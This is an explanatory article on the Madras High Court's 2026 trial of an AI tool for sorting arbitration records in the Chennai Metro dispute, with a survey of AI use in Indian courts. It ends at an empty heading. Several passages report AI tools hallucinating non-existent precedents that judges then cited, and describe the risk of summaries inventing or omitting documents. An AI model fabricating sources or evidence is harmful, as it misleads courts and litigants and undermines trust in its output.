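# The Madras High Court's first use of an AI tool to sort case documents

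## The Chennai Metro dispute and why its documents were hard to manage

On 28 January 2026 Justice N. Anand Venkatesh of the Madras High Court, in southern India, allowed the lawyers in a group of construction cases to try an AI tool called Superlaw Courts for a week. The tool organises, searches and summarises the papers filed in a case. The judge would still decide the cases himself. According to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Madras High Court green lights AI-assisted record analysis*, the court had never before permitted AI help of this kind.

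The Madras High Court is the highest court in the state of Tamil Nadu, and only the Supreme Court of India ranks above it. It sits in the state capital, Chennai, which was called Madras until 1996. The court hears appeals from lower courts and hears some other cases from the start. Under the Commercial Courts Act of 2015, its commercial division handles business disputes, including disputes over construction contracts and court cases that follow an arbitration. A single judge hears each case in that division, and the losing party can appeal to two judges of the same court.

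### A contract that stopped halfway

The dispute is between Chennai Metro Rail Limited (CMRL), the company behind the city's metro, and its contractor, the Gammon-OJSC Mosmetrostroy joint venture. CMRL is a public body in which the central government and the state of Tamil Nadu each hold half the shares, as the judge noted in the Madras High Court's *Chennai Metro Rail v. Transtonnelstroy Limited* (2025), a case about another contractor. Gammon India, a Mumbai civil engineering company incorporated in 1922, holds 51% of the joint venture, according to the annual report in its *Submission of the Notice of the 101st Annual General Meeting* (2024). Its partner, Mosmetrostroy, is a tunnelling firm from Moscow.

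In 2011 CMRL gave the venture two contracts for the line under Anna Salai, one of Chennai's main roads. Business Standard reported that the UAA-02 package was worth Rs 932.88 crore (a crore is ten million) and UAA-03 Rs 1,014.42 crore. Together they were worth about Rs 19.5 billion, or some 313 million euros by the figures in Tunnelbuilder's *India, Chennai*. Gammon was to build seven underground stations and Mosmetrostroy the twin tunnels along a 6.4 km stretch.

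A year after the contracts were awarded, CMRL sent Gammon a show-cause notice, a formal demand to explain why it should not face action, The Hindu reported. Mosmetrostroy left in May 2015. It was about halfway through its work on UAA-02, according to TunnelTalk's *Contractor walkout sparks Chennai Metro retender* (2016). Two months later, CMRL terminated Gammon's contract.

The two sides never agreed on why the Russians left. Mosmetrostroy blamed a dispute over payment. Metro Rail News' *Chennai Metro|CMRL defends move to end contyract* quoted a senior CMRL official who dismissed this, saying "They just walked out of the project". A local vendors' association alleged that Mosmetrostroy owed about Rs 29 crore. CMRL maintained that Gammon held the primary contract and had to finish the job whatever its partner did.

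CMRL then cashed a bank guarantee of Rs 100 crore, according to The Metro Rail Guy's *L&T and Afcons Bid to Complete Chennai Metro's Government Estate* (2015). A bank guarantee is a bank's promise to pay the customer if the contractor defaults, and a contractor of this size normally has to provide one. The same trade blog valued the material and equipment left on the sites at Rs 200 crore or more. CMRL invited new bids for the unfinished stations and tunnels, and another contractor, Afcons, took over tunnelling on part of the route. The Hindu's *Madras High Court to use AI to retrieve information from voluminous documents* (2026) describes the joint venture as having constructed some of Chennai's underground stations, but "partly constructed" would therefore be more accurate.

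CMRL ended the contract almost five years before the COVID-19 pandemic, so SupremeToday's *AI Integration in Judicial Processes* is wrong to attribute the dispute partly to disruption from the pandemic.

### The award and the money

The dispute went to arbitration, a private process in which arbitrators decide the case instead of a court. Parties agree to arbitrate, usually in a clause of their contract. The arbitrators form a tribunal, hear evidence and argument, and issue a binding decision called an arbitral award. The Arbitration and Conciliation Act, 1996, governs arbitration in India.

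The joint venture won at least part of its claim. In Gammon India's *Outcome of Board Meeting held on 20th February, 2024* (2024), the company told the stock exchanges that it had entered the CMRL award in its books at Rs 532 crore, of which Rs 123.08 crore was under appeal. This is an accounting figure, so the tribunal may have ordered a different sum. The award is in the joint venture's name, but Gammon booked all of it as its own, arguing that Mosmetrostroy owed it far more for abandoning the project than the Russian company's share of the award. Gammon's auditors wrote that they could not say whether all the money would end up with Gammon. Their next annual report, which appears on IIFL's *Gammon India Ltd Auditor Reports*, recorded that the accounting effects of the CMRL award had cut the year's profit before tax by Rs 324 crore.

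The tribunal probably ruled in 2021 or early 2022. The 2024 filing gives no date for the award, but the petitions against it carry 2022 numbers, and the Act allows three months for a challenge, with at most thirty days' grace. Gammon's accounts for the year to March 2022 fit this estimate because they include a loss of Rs 225.79 crore "on recognition of Award", though they do not name the project. An earlier date is possible because the Supreme Court suspended legal deadlines during the pandemic.

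Gammon badly needs the money. Gammon India's *Outcome of Board Meeting held on 30th May, 2026* (2026) shows that its short-term debts exceeded its short-term assets by more than Rs 12,700 crore at the end of March 2026. The same accounts list Rs 532.91 crore of income from awards that clients have asked courts to set aside. This total probably matches the Rs 532 crore CMRL award only by coincidence, since the company names no clients there and added Rs 100.90 crore of the total only in the latest year.

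### What a court may do with an award

A party that dislikes an award can file a petition under Section 34 of the Act, which allows a court to set the award aside on limited grounds. These mostly concern the fairness and validity of the process, such as a party having no proper chance to present its case or the tribunal deciding something outside the arbitration agreement. In an unrelated petition, No. 83 of 2022, the Madras High Court stressed that a Section 34 challenge is not an appeal.

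The ground that matters most for the paperwork is "patent illegality", an error plain on the face of a domestic award. Eight days before the AI order, Justice Venkatesh applied it in a small Madras High Court case, *Muthu Construction v. Union of India* (2026). A firm had contracted with Southern Railway to tidy the stone ballast along its tracks for about Rs 1.55 crore. The contract priced six kinds of work "per track metre". The railway measured each track separately for most of them, but for two it counted the up and down lines as one and so paid less. The arbitrators accepted this because of a supposed mutual understanding between the parties. Justice Venkatesh found the contract's terms clear and held that the arbitrators' reading was not even a possible one.

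He took the test from a 2021 Supreme Court judgment about Delhi's airport metro line. An award can be challenged if the arbitrator reads a clause as no fair-minded person would, decides matters outside the contract, makes a finding without evidence, or ignores vital evidence in reaching a finding.

Although the Act forbids the judge to reweigh the evidence, deciding the last two complaints can still mean going through the whole record, which is all the pleadings, evidence, awards and other papers filed in the case. Suppose CMRL argued that the tribunal had no evidence for part of the sum it awarded. The joint venture could rebut this with one letter or measurement sheet from anywhere in the file, so confirming CMRL's argument would require checking the whole file rather than a sample. If the complaint is that the tribunal ignored evidence, someone has to find the document and then check the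 award for any sign that the arbitrators dealt with it. The reports of the January order do not give the grounds the parties rely on, so the Chennai petitions may be narrower than these examples.

The Delhi metro case shows how much a single document can matter. As Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *How Many Bites of the Same Cherry Does It Take to Overturn* (2024) recounts, the company that ran the airport line won an award against the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation, and a single judge refused to set it aside. The corporation appealed under Section 37 of the Act, and two judges overturned much of the award. The Supreme Court restored the award in 2021 but reversed its decision in 2024, holding that the tribunal had ignored vital evidence, in particular a safety certificate for the line.

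A party that wins an award may still have to go to court to collect the money. Section 36 lets it enforce the award like a court decree by filing an execution petition. A pending challenge does not automatically stop enforcement. The losing side has to ask for a stay, and the court may require it to deposit money first. The operator of the Delhi line was pursuing enforcement in the Delhi High Court's *Delhi Airport Metro Express v. Delhi Metro Rail Corporation* (2022) two years before it lost the award. Courts can also make temporary orders under Section 9, for example to stop a party from cashing a bank guarantee while the main dispute continues.

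### Ten connected cases

The Chennai batch seems to include all these kinds of proceeding. *Madras HC Permits Use Of Artificial Intelligence System in Arbitration Proceedings* (Sourav, 2026) gives No. 247 of 2022 as the lead case, and SupremeToday lists the rest. "Arb. O.P. (Com. Div.)" stands for an arbitration original petition in the commercial division.

| Case numbers | What a case of this kind asks for |
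|---|---|
| Arb. O.P. (Com. Div.) Nos. 247, 248, 250 and 251 of 2022 | Almost certainly, to set aside an award (Section 34) |
| Arbitration applications Nos. 291 and 292 of 2021 | Temporary protection, probably over bank guarantees |
| Applications Nos. 2885 and 2887 of 2023 | Uncertain; SupremeToday describes them as requests to appoint arbitrators |
| Execution petitions Nos. 54 and 55 of 2024 | Enforcement of an award (Section 36) |

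The description of the 2023 applications is doubtful, since parties rarely need new arbitrators once they are disputing an award. RawLaw's *Madras High Court allows structured use of artificial intelligence in arbitration matters* mentions petitions under the Act, applications about bank guarantees and execution proceedings, but no requests for arbitrators. SupremeToday also names ICICI Bank, Bank of Baroda and Corporation Bank as having a stake in the cases. In March 2023, Gammon listed the first two among the lenders it had failed to repay.

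The numbers come in pairs, perhaps because each of the two construction contracts produced its own set of cases, although Gammon's accounts mention a single award. According to SupremeToday, each side is the petitioner in some of the cases. Such cross petitions are common. Law Senate's *Reasoned award cannot be interfered* describes a case that Justice Venkatesh decided in September 2025, in which Southern Railway and its contractor had each filed a petition over a Rs 5.52 crore contract for station foundations that was due to be completed in 2001. Another CMRL contractor, the Transtonnelstroy-Afcons venture, took part in four linked appeals at the Madras High Court.

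These overlapping petitions produce many duplicate documents, because each petition is a separate file and whoever brings it has to attach the award, the contract and the documents it relies on. If both sides challenge the same award, the court receives two copies of it, and the execution petition adds a third. The letters and invoices behind the award may also arrive several times, with different exhibit and page numbers, so page 400 in one file may be page 90 in another. Removing everything that looks like a duplicate is risky, because two nearly identical letters may be a draft and the version someone actually sent, and a contract dispute can be entirely about the difference between them.

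A batch like this also contains scans, which a computer cannot search until software has turned the images into text. The Hindu called the documents "voluminous" but gave no page count. For a rough sense of scale, the contracts were worth more than a thousand times the one in *Muthu Construction*, where a dispute over the meaning of "track metre" required a 22-page order. The Hindu reported that Superlaw Courts was meant to save time on manual searching and cross-referencing.

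### Why a summary can be risky

Ordinary search software can find a word in a scanned letter. Software that also explains the letter in new sentences now almost always uses a language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. The model builds its answer by predicting what text is likely to come next, so it can hallucinate, which means producing output that sounds plausible but is false or has no support in the source. For example, a model summarising a construction dispute might refer to a notice of delay that nobody sent.

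In a Section 34 case, that kind of mistake would directly affect the point in issue. If an award rests on no evidence, a fictitious notice could make it look sound. A summary that leaves out a real document could make a proper finding look baseless, or hide the paper that the arbitrators ignored. The omission is probably harder to catch, because a lawyer who doubts an invented notice can ask to see it, but a document missing from the summary gives the reader nothing to look up.

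## AI in Indian courts before January 2026, and what was new in Madras

Indian courts had been using AI for about six years before the Madras High Court tried the sorting tool, mostly for translation and clerical work. Some had also tried software that reads and summarises case files, so the claim that Madras was first needs checking.

### From translating judgments to reading case files

The Supreme Court issues its judgments in English, which many of the people affected by them cannot read. On 26 November 2019 it introduced SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software; "vidhik anuvaad" is Hindi for "legal translation"). The law minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, in 2019 that SUVAS was for translating the court's judgments into nine languages, including Tamil. The electronics and IT ministry gave technical support, according to siliconindia's *Supreme Court Unveils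 AI Translation for Regional Language Proceedings*. In a press release quoted by Business Insider India, the court called SUVAS "the first step towards the introduction of Artificial Intelligence in judicial domain".

Translation started slowly. Supreme Court Observer's *The Supreme Court's Translation Project is Slowing to a Halt* counted only 31 judgments translated after 1 March 2020. Output later rose steeply, though the published totals conflict. *White Paper on AI* (Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), from the Supreme Court's research centre, reports about 36,000 judgments translated in 2023 alone. Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *India* (2025) gives 31,184 as the total to date. A running total cannot be smaller than one year's output, so either one number is wrong or the two count different things.

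Every SUVAS translation carries a disclaimer that the court is not responsible for mistakes. The developers found that regional languages had no agreed words for many legal terms, and the Bar Council of India has been compiling a shared vocabulary. SUVAS mainly translates judgments already delivered, so a bad translation may mislead a reader but cannot change the result of that case. If software summarises the evidence for a judge who has yet to decide, a mistake could affect the decision.

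The Supreme Court took up that harder task in 2021. Its AI committee launched SUPACE, the Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court's Efficiency, on 6 April of that year, as Ojha (2021), in *Won't Let Artificial Intelligence Do Decision Making*, reported. ManCorp Innovation Labs, a start-up with a team of 40, helped build it. IndiaAI, a government website, describes four parts:

- a file viewer that converts PDFs into text
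- a chatbot that gives a quick overview of the case
- a fact-extraction system that sets out matters such as the chronology
- a word processor for drafting

Users trained the system by marking up the information it extracted.

ManCorp had tried some of these functions in two other High Courts. BloombergQuint reported that the company built a chatbot for automated document review for the Jharkhand High Court. It also wrote software for the Patna High Court to suggest which judges should hear a case, based on their experience of the subject. ManCorp's chief executive, Manthan Trivedi, called both projects "pilots of small features" that the Supreme Court later adopted in SUPACE.

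The Chief Justice at the time, S.A. Bobde, promised that judges would still make all decisions. A month after the launch, the Internet Freedom Foundation complained in *Keeping Pace with Supace* (2021) that there was still almost no public information about how the system would work.

*From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), a government paper from the Press Information Bureau dated two weeks after the January order, states that SUPACE was still experimental and not yet in regular judicial use. Other sources give the impression that judges already use it routinely. BloombergQuint wrote in 2021 that the Supreme Court had deployed it, and Bhaskar and colleagues describe it in the present tense as reducing the time judges spend on document review. The government paper is better evidence because it is more recent and deals directly with the system's status.

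Two later tools seem to have got further. The National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, developed AI Saransh, which summarises the pleadings (the documents in which each side sets out its case). Bhaskar and colleagues write that it was "currently being used" in late 2025 to help judges grasp the disputed issues quickly. They also describe LegRAA, a research assistant that analyses pleadings and judgments and prepares briefs, summaries of the issues and lists of precedents. According to the Press Information Bureau, the tool has no role in recommending outcomes.

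### The bail order that quoted ChatGPT

Some judges used existing AI tools before their courts had built any. In March 2023 Justice Anoop Chitkara (2023) of the Punjab and Haryana High Court, in northern India, refused bail to a man accused of taking part in a fatal assault, in *Jaswinder Singh @ Jassi Versus State of Punjab and another*. His order also reproduced a question he had put to ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot: "What is the jurisprudence on bail when the assailants assaulted with cruelty?"

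According to ChatGPT's answer, a judge might be less inclined to grant bail in such a case or might set the amount very high, but defendants are presumed innocent and could still get bail if they posed no danger and were unlikely to flee. The answer cited no statute or judgment and did not mention India. Justice Chitkara wrote that he had included it only to give a broader picture, that it was not an opinion on the merits, and that the trial court should ignore it.

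The order does not show that the judge, Chitkara, stopped the hearing to type his question, as *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern* (Pandit and Zaffar, 2026) reports. He finished hearing the case on 21 February and gave his decision on 27 March. The question appears under the heading "Post-reasoning", after he had refused bail because of the injuries, the weapon that police recovered and the man's criminal history. According to the order, then, the chatbot did not affect the decision, though the sequence of paragraphs does not prove when he opened ChatGPT. Chitkara does not mention giving the lawyers a chance to respond to the answer.

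According to the Oxford Institute, the Manipur High Court used ChatGPT for research in a May 2024 case after the state failed to supply the service rules for a village defence force. In August 2023 the shoe company Christian Louboutin relied on a ChatGPT answer to show that it was known for its red soles. The Delhi High Court ruled for the company but rejected the ChatGPT answer, because a chatbot's answers depend on how the user words the question and their accuracy is uncertain.

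Asking a general chatbot about the law is different from searching the papers in a case. The chatbot that Justice Chitkara used relied on training text from many sources of varying quality. Its answer cited no documents, so checking it meant researching the law from scratch. Such a system can also hallucinate precedents. Bhaskar and colleagues report that a trial judge in Karnataka used AI to draft parts of a judgment and cited rulings that did not exist. A tax tribunal had to withdraw an order for a similar reason. In a land dispute in Andhra Pradesh, a judge relied on four fictitious precedents, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court described such a ruling as misconduct, according to Pandit and Zaffar.

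A lawyer in the Chennai Metro dispute might want to know when the contractor first complained about late payment. Software restricted to the record first searches it for relevant passages, a step called retrieval. A language model then writes an answer from those passages. The opposing lawyer has the same file and can check the date in the contractor's letter. If nobody filed such a letter, the right answer is that the record does not contain one.

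This kind of software could have properly answered Justice Chitkara's question only if one of the parties had filed the relevant judgments. Restricting it to the filed documents makes its answers easier to check, but Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a model limited to a small body of data can still make mistakes, so a person has to check its output.

### Checking forms and typing testimony

In October 2023 the Supreme Court of India signed an agreement with IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai. The court's *MOUs signed between Supreme Court and IIT Madras* (2023) lists transcription, summarisation, translation and process automation among the planned work. One result was a tool that checks new filings for defects.

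Court officials normally check filings by hand for missing annexures, incomplete affidavits and wrong formatting, and the lawyer has to correct whatever they find. The developers trained their software on thousands of earlier filings to recognise common defects. It reads scanned pages with optical character recognition (OCR) and flags possible problems for an official to review. In February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau, the tool was still being piloted with a limited group of Advocates-on-Record, the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court.

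The AI tool that spread furthest in the trial courts does the simpler job of turning speech into text. It comes from Adalat AI, a non-profit named after the Urdu word for court and founded by Utkarsh Saxena, a Supreme Court lawyer, and Arghya Bhattacharya, an engineer. In a talk published as Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025), Bhattacharya said that 90% of India's courts have no stenographer. In those courts, the judge stops the witness to write down the answer by hand before the lawyer asks the next question.

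All the figures for Adalat AI's reach come from the organisation itself, and they are not entirely consistent. Bhattacharya told IIIT Hyderabad (2025), his old university, that the software was in more than 3,000 courts by September 2025, or 15–20% of Indian courts. In the Stanford talk a month later, he said it was in more than 4,000 courtrooms in nine states, which he put at 10–15% of the judiciary and later in the talk at 20% of courts. The percentages are rough at best, since his main estimate of the share fell while the number of courtrooms rose.

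The claims about speed need even more care. At Stanford, Bhattacharya said that judges using such technology produced two to three times as much. For example, a judge who used to record three witness depositions a day could now record six to eight. He also said that cases took 30–50% less time to resolve. In the IIIT Hyderabad interview, however, he applied the same 30–50% only to clerical work such as transcription and dictation in pilot courts, and said that the effect on whole cases was still under study. The narrower claim is easier to believe because cases also wait for lawyers, witnesses and free dates, and faster typing doesn't shorten those waits. When Bhattacharya gave his talk, Adalat AI was running a randomised trial comparing judges who had the software with judges who did not.

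Kerala, which borders Tamil Nadu, made the tool compulsory. Its High Court began with a pilot in four trial courts in Ernakulam district on 1 February 2025. LiveLaw's *Kerala High Court Makes AI-Based Transcription Tool Mandatory* (2025) lists the four courts, including one that tries cases of sexual violence against women and children. A memorandum of 27 September then required all trial courts in the state to record witness depositions with Adalat AI from 1 November, according to Moneylife's *Kerala Becomes 1st State To Make AI-based Witness Recording Mandatory* (2025).

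Previously, the judge wrote down the testimony or had a typist do it, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool* (2025). Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025) reported that if the software fails, judges may switch only to a platform that the High Court's IT directorate has vetted.

Adalat AI has also been moving towards the kind of work Superlaw Courts does. Bhattacharya gave the example of a 1,000-page charge sheet, the document in which police set out a criminal case. A judge could ask a question about it, and the software would highlight the relevant passages and cite them in its answer. He described this as a much more advanced use than transcription, which the group started with because it requires little reasoning from a model.

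### Kerala's rules for its district courts

Two months before that memorandum, the Kerala High Court issued a policy on AI for the state's district judges and their staff, including interns and law clerks. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* sets out the policy's ten guidelines, which depend on whether the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved a tool.

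| Use of AI | Rule for Kerala's district courts |
|---|---|
| Cloud services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, unless approved | Avoid |
| Scheduling and court management | Approved tools only, with human supervision at all times |
| Legal research | Approved tools only; the judge must verify every citation |
| Translation | A qualified translator or the judge must verify the result |
| Reaching any finding, relief, order or judgment | Forbidden in all circumstances |

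An approved tool may also summarise case records (Jhalnia, 2025, *Bench and Bot*). Staff may use each tool only for its assigned purpose. Courts must keep a detailed log of every use, including which tool they used and how a person checked the result. Anyone who notices an error must report it to the principal district court, which passes it to the High Court's IT department. Judges and staff must attend training, and breaching the policy can lead to disciplinary action, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice.

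In its policy, the Kerala High Court accepted that AI could be useful but warned that indiscriminate use could violate privacy, put data at risk and weaken trust in judicial decisions (quoted in The Leaflet's *What is the Kerala HC's new AI policy all about*). The rule on cloud services is meant to keep personal details and privileged communications confidential, since a judge who pastes a witness statement into a public chatbot sends it to an outside company. This helps explain why the court told judges in July to avoid ChatGPT and ordered them in September to use Adalat AI. Adalat AI says it runs its own models on servers in India and encrypts the data so that no third party can read it.

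Jhalnia criticises the policy for leaving out the High Court. District judges work under strict limits, while High Court judges, whose mistakes do more damage, have none. The objection is fair, especially because the best-known Indian example of a judge consulting a chatbot came from a High Court.

Kerala's policy did not apply in Chennai, which is in another state, but it shows where an experiment like the one in Madras becomes difficult. Finding a letter or summarising a pleading fits within what Kerala allows. Justice Venkatesh also planned to have AI help draft the facts, which are often what the parties disagree about in a dispute like this one. If the draft stated that the contractor caused a delay, instead of recording that CMRL alleged one, it would contain a finding and not just a summary.

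### A summarising tool in Singapore

Outside India, judges were already using AI summaries of live cases. Cheng (2025) reported in *Singapore Courts rolls out new AI tool* that magistrates in Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals, where people represent themselves, could use a summarising tool from 10 September 2025. The people bringing and defending claims were due to get it from November. The Singapore courts built the tool with Harvey, a legal AI company that had worked with them since 2023 and had already supplied a tool for translating court documents.

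The tool summarises each side's case and evidence and sets out the factual and legal issues. The courts said magistrates needed help because parties were submitting more and more WhatsApp messages and emails. They also said the tool gives factual summaries but no legal advice about a particular case.

Singapore went further than Madras by using AI to work out which legal issues a dispute raises. That takes some legal judgment, and Justice Venkatesh ruled out any legal inference by Superlaw Courts. But a small claim usually involves far fewer documents than a metro contract, so a magistrate who doubts a summary has a realistic chance of reading them all.

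### First in Madras or first in India?

In the January order, Justice Venkatesh called the Chennai dispute the first case in which "the Court" would use AI assistance. In such an order, "the Court" would normally mean the Madras High Court, and Bar and Bench understood it that way. SupremeToday claimed much more broadly that this was the first such use of AI "in an Indian court".

The larger claim does not hold up. If "such use" means any AI help with court work, SUVAS came more than six years earlier, and thousands of courtrooms were already using Adalat AI. If it means help with deciding a particular case, Justice Chitkara's bail order may be an earlier example, although he said the chatbot had no bearing on the merits. Saurabh Malik of The Tribune reported in 2023 that the order was perhaps the country's first decision to use AI in that way.

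SupremeToday's claim looks strongest if it covers only software that reads and summarises case papers, but there is evidence of earlier use even in that category. Judges were using AI Saransh to summarise pleadings by November 2025, and the Jharkhand High Court had tested its document-review chatbot before SUPACE launched in 2021. SUPACE itself is inconclusive evidence because it never reached regular use.

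The Madras court's openness about using the tool may be new in India. LatestLaws (2026) reported that both parties consented. The judge had the tool demonstrated in open court and ordered a log of the questions that he and the lawyers asked. None of the accounts of earlier tools describes a similar arrangement in a named case. But Indian courts publish little about the software judges use in their own offices, so an earlier example could easily have gone unnoticed.

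The Oxford Institute reports that the Supreme Court and 16 of India's 25 High Courts use a commercial platform called Nyaay AI, whose functions include checking filings and translating documents. It does not name the 16, so staff at the Madras High Court may already have been using AI for administrative work. The history therefore supports only a narrower claim, that this was the first time the Madras High Court openly allowed AI to help with the record of a case it was about to decide.

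## What the order of 28 January 2026 allowed and forbade

On 28 January 2026, Justice Venkatesh watched a demonstration of Superlaw Courts. In a common order, meaning one order for all the connected cases, he let the lawyers try the tool for a week and recorded a plan for using it afterwards. He decided nothing about the metro contracts that day.

Some coverage overstated what the court had done. LatestLaws' *HC agrees to consider an AI Analysed Arbitral Record* (2026) said that the court had "adopted" the system and that the tool would help with "verifying facts". Bar and Bench more accurately called it a "controlled trial". The judge wrote that AI "is going to be used", and he made the lawyers on both sides responsible for verifying the facts. On the day of the order, there was not yet an AI-assisted draft to verify.

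### The demonstration and the week's trial

The judge and the lawyers on both sides took part in the demonstration, which was held in open court. Sivanandaraj, a senior advocate, and P.J. Rishikesh appeared for the joint venture, and K. Harishankar appeared for CMRL. The Hindu wrote that Justice Venkatesh had "zeroed in on" Superlaw Courts with the lawyers' agreement, which suggests that he chose the tool. The news reports do not explain how he found it or whether he looked at any others.

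Both sides also received a detailed note on how the tool works, which went onto the court's record. The judge then recorded that the parties and the court were satisfied "prima facie" with the tool's method. Judges use this phrase, Latin for "at first sight", for a provisional view that they may change once they know more.

A demonstration could justify little more than a provisional view. It can show that a tool finds a letter when someone asks for it, but a handful of questions in a courtroom is very little evidence of how often the tool would miss one. The extracts from the order that Sourav and SupremeToday published don't specify which documents the court used for the demonstration or what anyone asked.

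The week's trial was a more serious test. The lawyers agreed to use the tool and then report to the judge on how well it worked. They were well placed to find its mistakes, because each side already knew which documents helped its own case. The joint venture's lawyers, for example, had every reason to notice and complain if the tool overlooked a letter that supported their client. But the lawyers were less likely to notice if the tool missed a document that both sides had forgotten, which is also the kind of document a search tool is most useful for finding.

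The published extracts set no pass mark for the trial and no list of things to test. They also don't cover what would happen if only one side was satisfied. The lawyers could have designed simple tests themselves, such as asking the tool who won the 2011 cricket World Cup. Nearly any language model can answer that, but a tool confined to the papers of a construction dispute should reply that the documents don't contain the answer.

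### Promises in the note and directions from the judge

Most of the well-known limits in the order describe how the tool, Superlaw Courts, behaves. According to the working note, it uses only the documents provided for the case and offers no legal views. The order contains only a few instructions about how people must use it.

The news reports don't clearly separate what the court said from what the note said. Sourav credits nearly every limit to the court, with phrases such as "the Court observed". Bar and Bench credits some limits to the note but writes that the court "emphasised" the ban on legal inference. SupremeToday, however, quotes the passage on legal inference as part of the note, under a short heading like those in product descriptions. The Hindu reports several limits as things "the judge was told".

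These accounts are compatible if Justice Venkatesh copied or summarised the note in his order, which is probably what happened. The order would then contain the note's words, but he would not have found them to be true. His own finding was only that he was provisionally satisfied with how the tool worked.

| What the order covers | Status |
|---|---|
| The tool uses only the documents provided for the case | Description from the working note |
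| It consults no outside sources or general knowledge | Description from the working note |
| It replies "not found" when the record has no traceable answer | Description from the working note |
| It gives no legal inference and no view on credibility or intent | Description from the working note, though some reports credit the judge |
| Lawyers try the tool for a week and report back | Direction of the court, which the lawyers accepted |
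| A link shows how the lawyers and the court used the tool | Direction of the court |
| Both sides receive a draft of the facts and arguments to check | Plan agreed at the hearing and recorded by the judge |
| Reliance on AI ends once the draft has gone to both sides | The judge's own statement |

The difference would matter if the tool included a fact from its training data in an answer. The note would have been inaccurate, but nobody would have disobeyed the judge, because the published extracts contain no order requiring the developer or anyone else to prevent this. If the lawyers noticed the mistake, they could still object with good reason, since they had agreed to the trial based on that note.

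Under the judge's own cut-off, reliance on AI would end once the draft had gone to both sides, and he would decide the cases without it. The cut-off limited what people did, so he could keep to it however well or badly the software worked.

### What the limits would mean in practice

The first limit is slightly looser than it sounds. Bar and Bench says the tool works only on documents "filed in the particular case", but the wording Sourav quotes is "the documents provided for the matter". Whoever uploads the documents therefore controls what the tool can find. The tool would stay within its limits but give a misleading answer if someone left out a volume of exhibits, and it would presumably treat an uploaded letter that neither side had filed like any other document. The lawyers would have to compare the uploaded documents with the court's file to rule out either problem.

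The promise to reply "not found" is also qualified: it applies when the record does not contain the information "in a traceable form". A faint carbon copy or a handwritten site diary may contain the answer in a form that the software can't read. The tool would then wrongly report that the information is not in the documents provided. This is dangerous if one side argues that the tribunal had no evidence for a finding. A lawyer should keep looking after a "not found" reply, because it doesn't prove that the evidence doesn't exist.

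Even so, a tool that reports a gap is much better than one that fills it with an invented letter. According to SupremeToday's extract, the note contained a promise of "no hallucination or gap-filling". That is a strong promise for any product built on a language model, and the court could not have confirmed it in an afternoon.

The ban on interpreting intent is harder to apply than the other limits, because ordinary verbs often imply why someone acted. For example, writing that Mosmetrostroy "abandoned the works" on the metro project, rather than that it "stopped work in May 2015", adopts CMRL's version of a disputed exit. A tool that summarises thousands of pages has to make such choices constantly, and it may copy a loaded verb from one side's letter.

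Credibility is simpler to handle, at least in principle. If two site reports give different dates for the same event, the tool should present both and leave the judge to decide which report to believe. But a short summary might leave out one of the dates.

It isn't obvious what counts as legal inference. Suppose a contract gives the contractor 28 days to notify a claim, and the letter arrives on day 35. The tool may quote the clause and give the date of the letter, but it's unclear whether it may add that the letter was seven days late. A junior lawyer preparing a chronology would routinely add this, but the parties might dispute it if they disagree about when the 28 days began. According to the note, the tool "only presents what the documents state", so on a strict reading it should give only the clause and the date, which makes it slightly less useful but much safer.

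### The interaction log

Justice Venkatesh ordered a separate link where anyone could see the interactions with the AI tool. The log was to cover the lawyers on both sides and the court, including the judge's own questions.

SupremeToday quotes his two closely related reasons. The link would increase transparency, and it would create a "comfort level" for people who read the order and wondered how much the algorithm had helped. He described the help as sought "while deciding the case", which fits poorly with the promise that AI would have no part in the decision. He may just have meant "during the case". But his actual wording is arguably more candid, because a judge who reads an AI-assisted statement of the facts before ruling has had some help with the ruling, even if he does all the legal reasoning himself.

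In 2026 the Delhi High Court heard an appeal in a dispute over tickets worth about Rs 1.09 crore and suspected that the district judge had used AI software to write the judgment. The court could not be certain without further examination, and it could not tell whether the judge had reviewed the text properly. A log would have quickly shown whether the judge had used AI. It would have been less help in assessing the review, because a record of what someone asked a machine doesn't show how carefully they read the reply.

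The Madras log covers only interactions with Superlaw Courts, so it would not record a question that someone typed into ChatGPT on a phone. If the developer's staff ran the software to produce the draft order, the log might also omit their instructions, since the direction mentions only the lawyers and the court. Those instructions could matter more than any single question, because they would shape the whole account of the facts.

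It is also unclear how much the log would show. Bar and Bench understood that it would show all interactions. The judge wrote that readers could find out the "level of interaction", and a list of dates and the number of queries might be enough for that.

A full log would reveal a good deal about the judge's thinking. If he asked five times about the bank guarantee and never about the delays in tunnelling, a reader would guess which issue worried him. The wording of a question can reveal even more. "When did CMRL first complain about slow progress?" is neutral, but "Find evidence that the contractor was at fault" would alarm the contractor. Publication has a real benefit here, because if a judge searched the record for only one side's evidence, the other side would want to know.

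Judges who know that strangers will read every query may avoid basic questions ("What is a diaphragm wall?") or half-formed ones. They normally work through a case in private, writing notes that nobody else reads and trying out ideas on their clerks that turn out to be wrong. The losing side would have an incentive to search the log for signs of confusion or bias to use on appeal. A cautious judge might instead ask a clerk to run the search, or go back to the paper file. If a clerk ran it, the log would probably still record the query, but it would no longer show what the judge wanted to know.

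But judges already think aloud in public when they question lawyers during hearings, and lawyers know not to treat each question as a ruling. Justice Venkatesh also volunteered for the log, so it is unlikely to have inhibited him much. Still, unlike a misguided question in court, which the lawyer can correct on the spot, a query typed in chambers goes uncorrected and may look worse to someone who reads it a year later without context.

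The lawyers arguably had more to lose than the judge. Legal teams keep their preparation from each other, and a list of searches is a fairly good guide to a team's strategy. If CMRL's lawyers searched repeatedly for proof that they had answered a letter, the joint venture's lawyers would learn that the letter was a weak point. Lawyers who expected their opponents to read the log would have had good reason to ask only bland questions, which would have made the week a poor test of the tool.

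Opening the link only once the judge had given his decision would solve much of this, because neither side could then use it to anticipate the other's arguments or play to the judge's concerns. His explanation refers to people reading "the order", which suggests that he may have intended the link for readers of that decision. It isn't clear from the published extracts when the link was to open. The appeal problem would remain, but that seems worth accepting, because a party that loses a case worth hundreds of crores is entitled to know what the judge asked an AI tool about it.

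### What the parties agreed to

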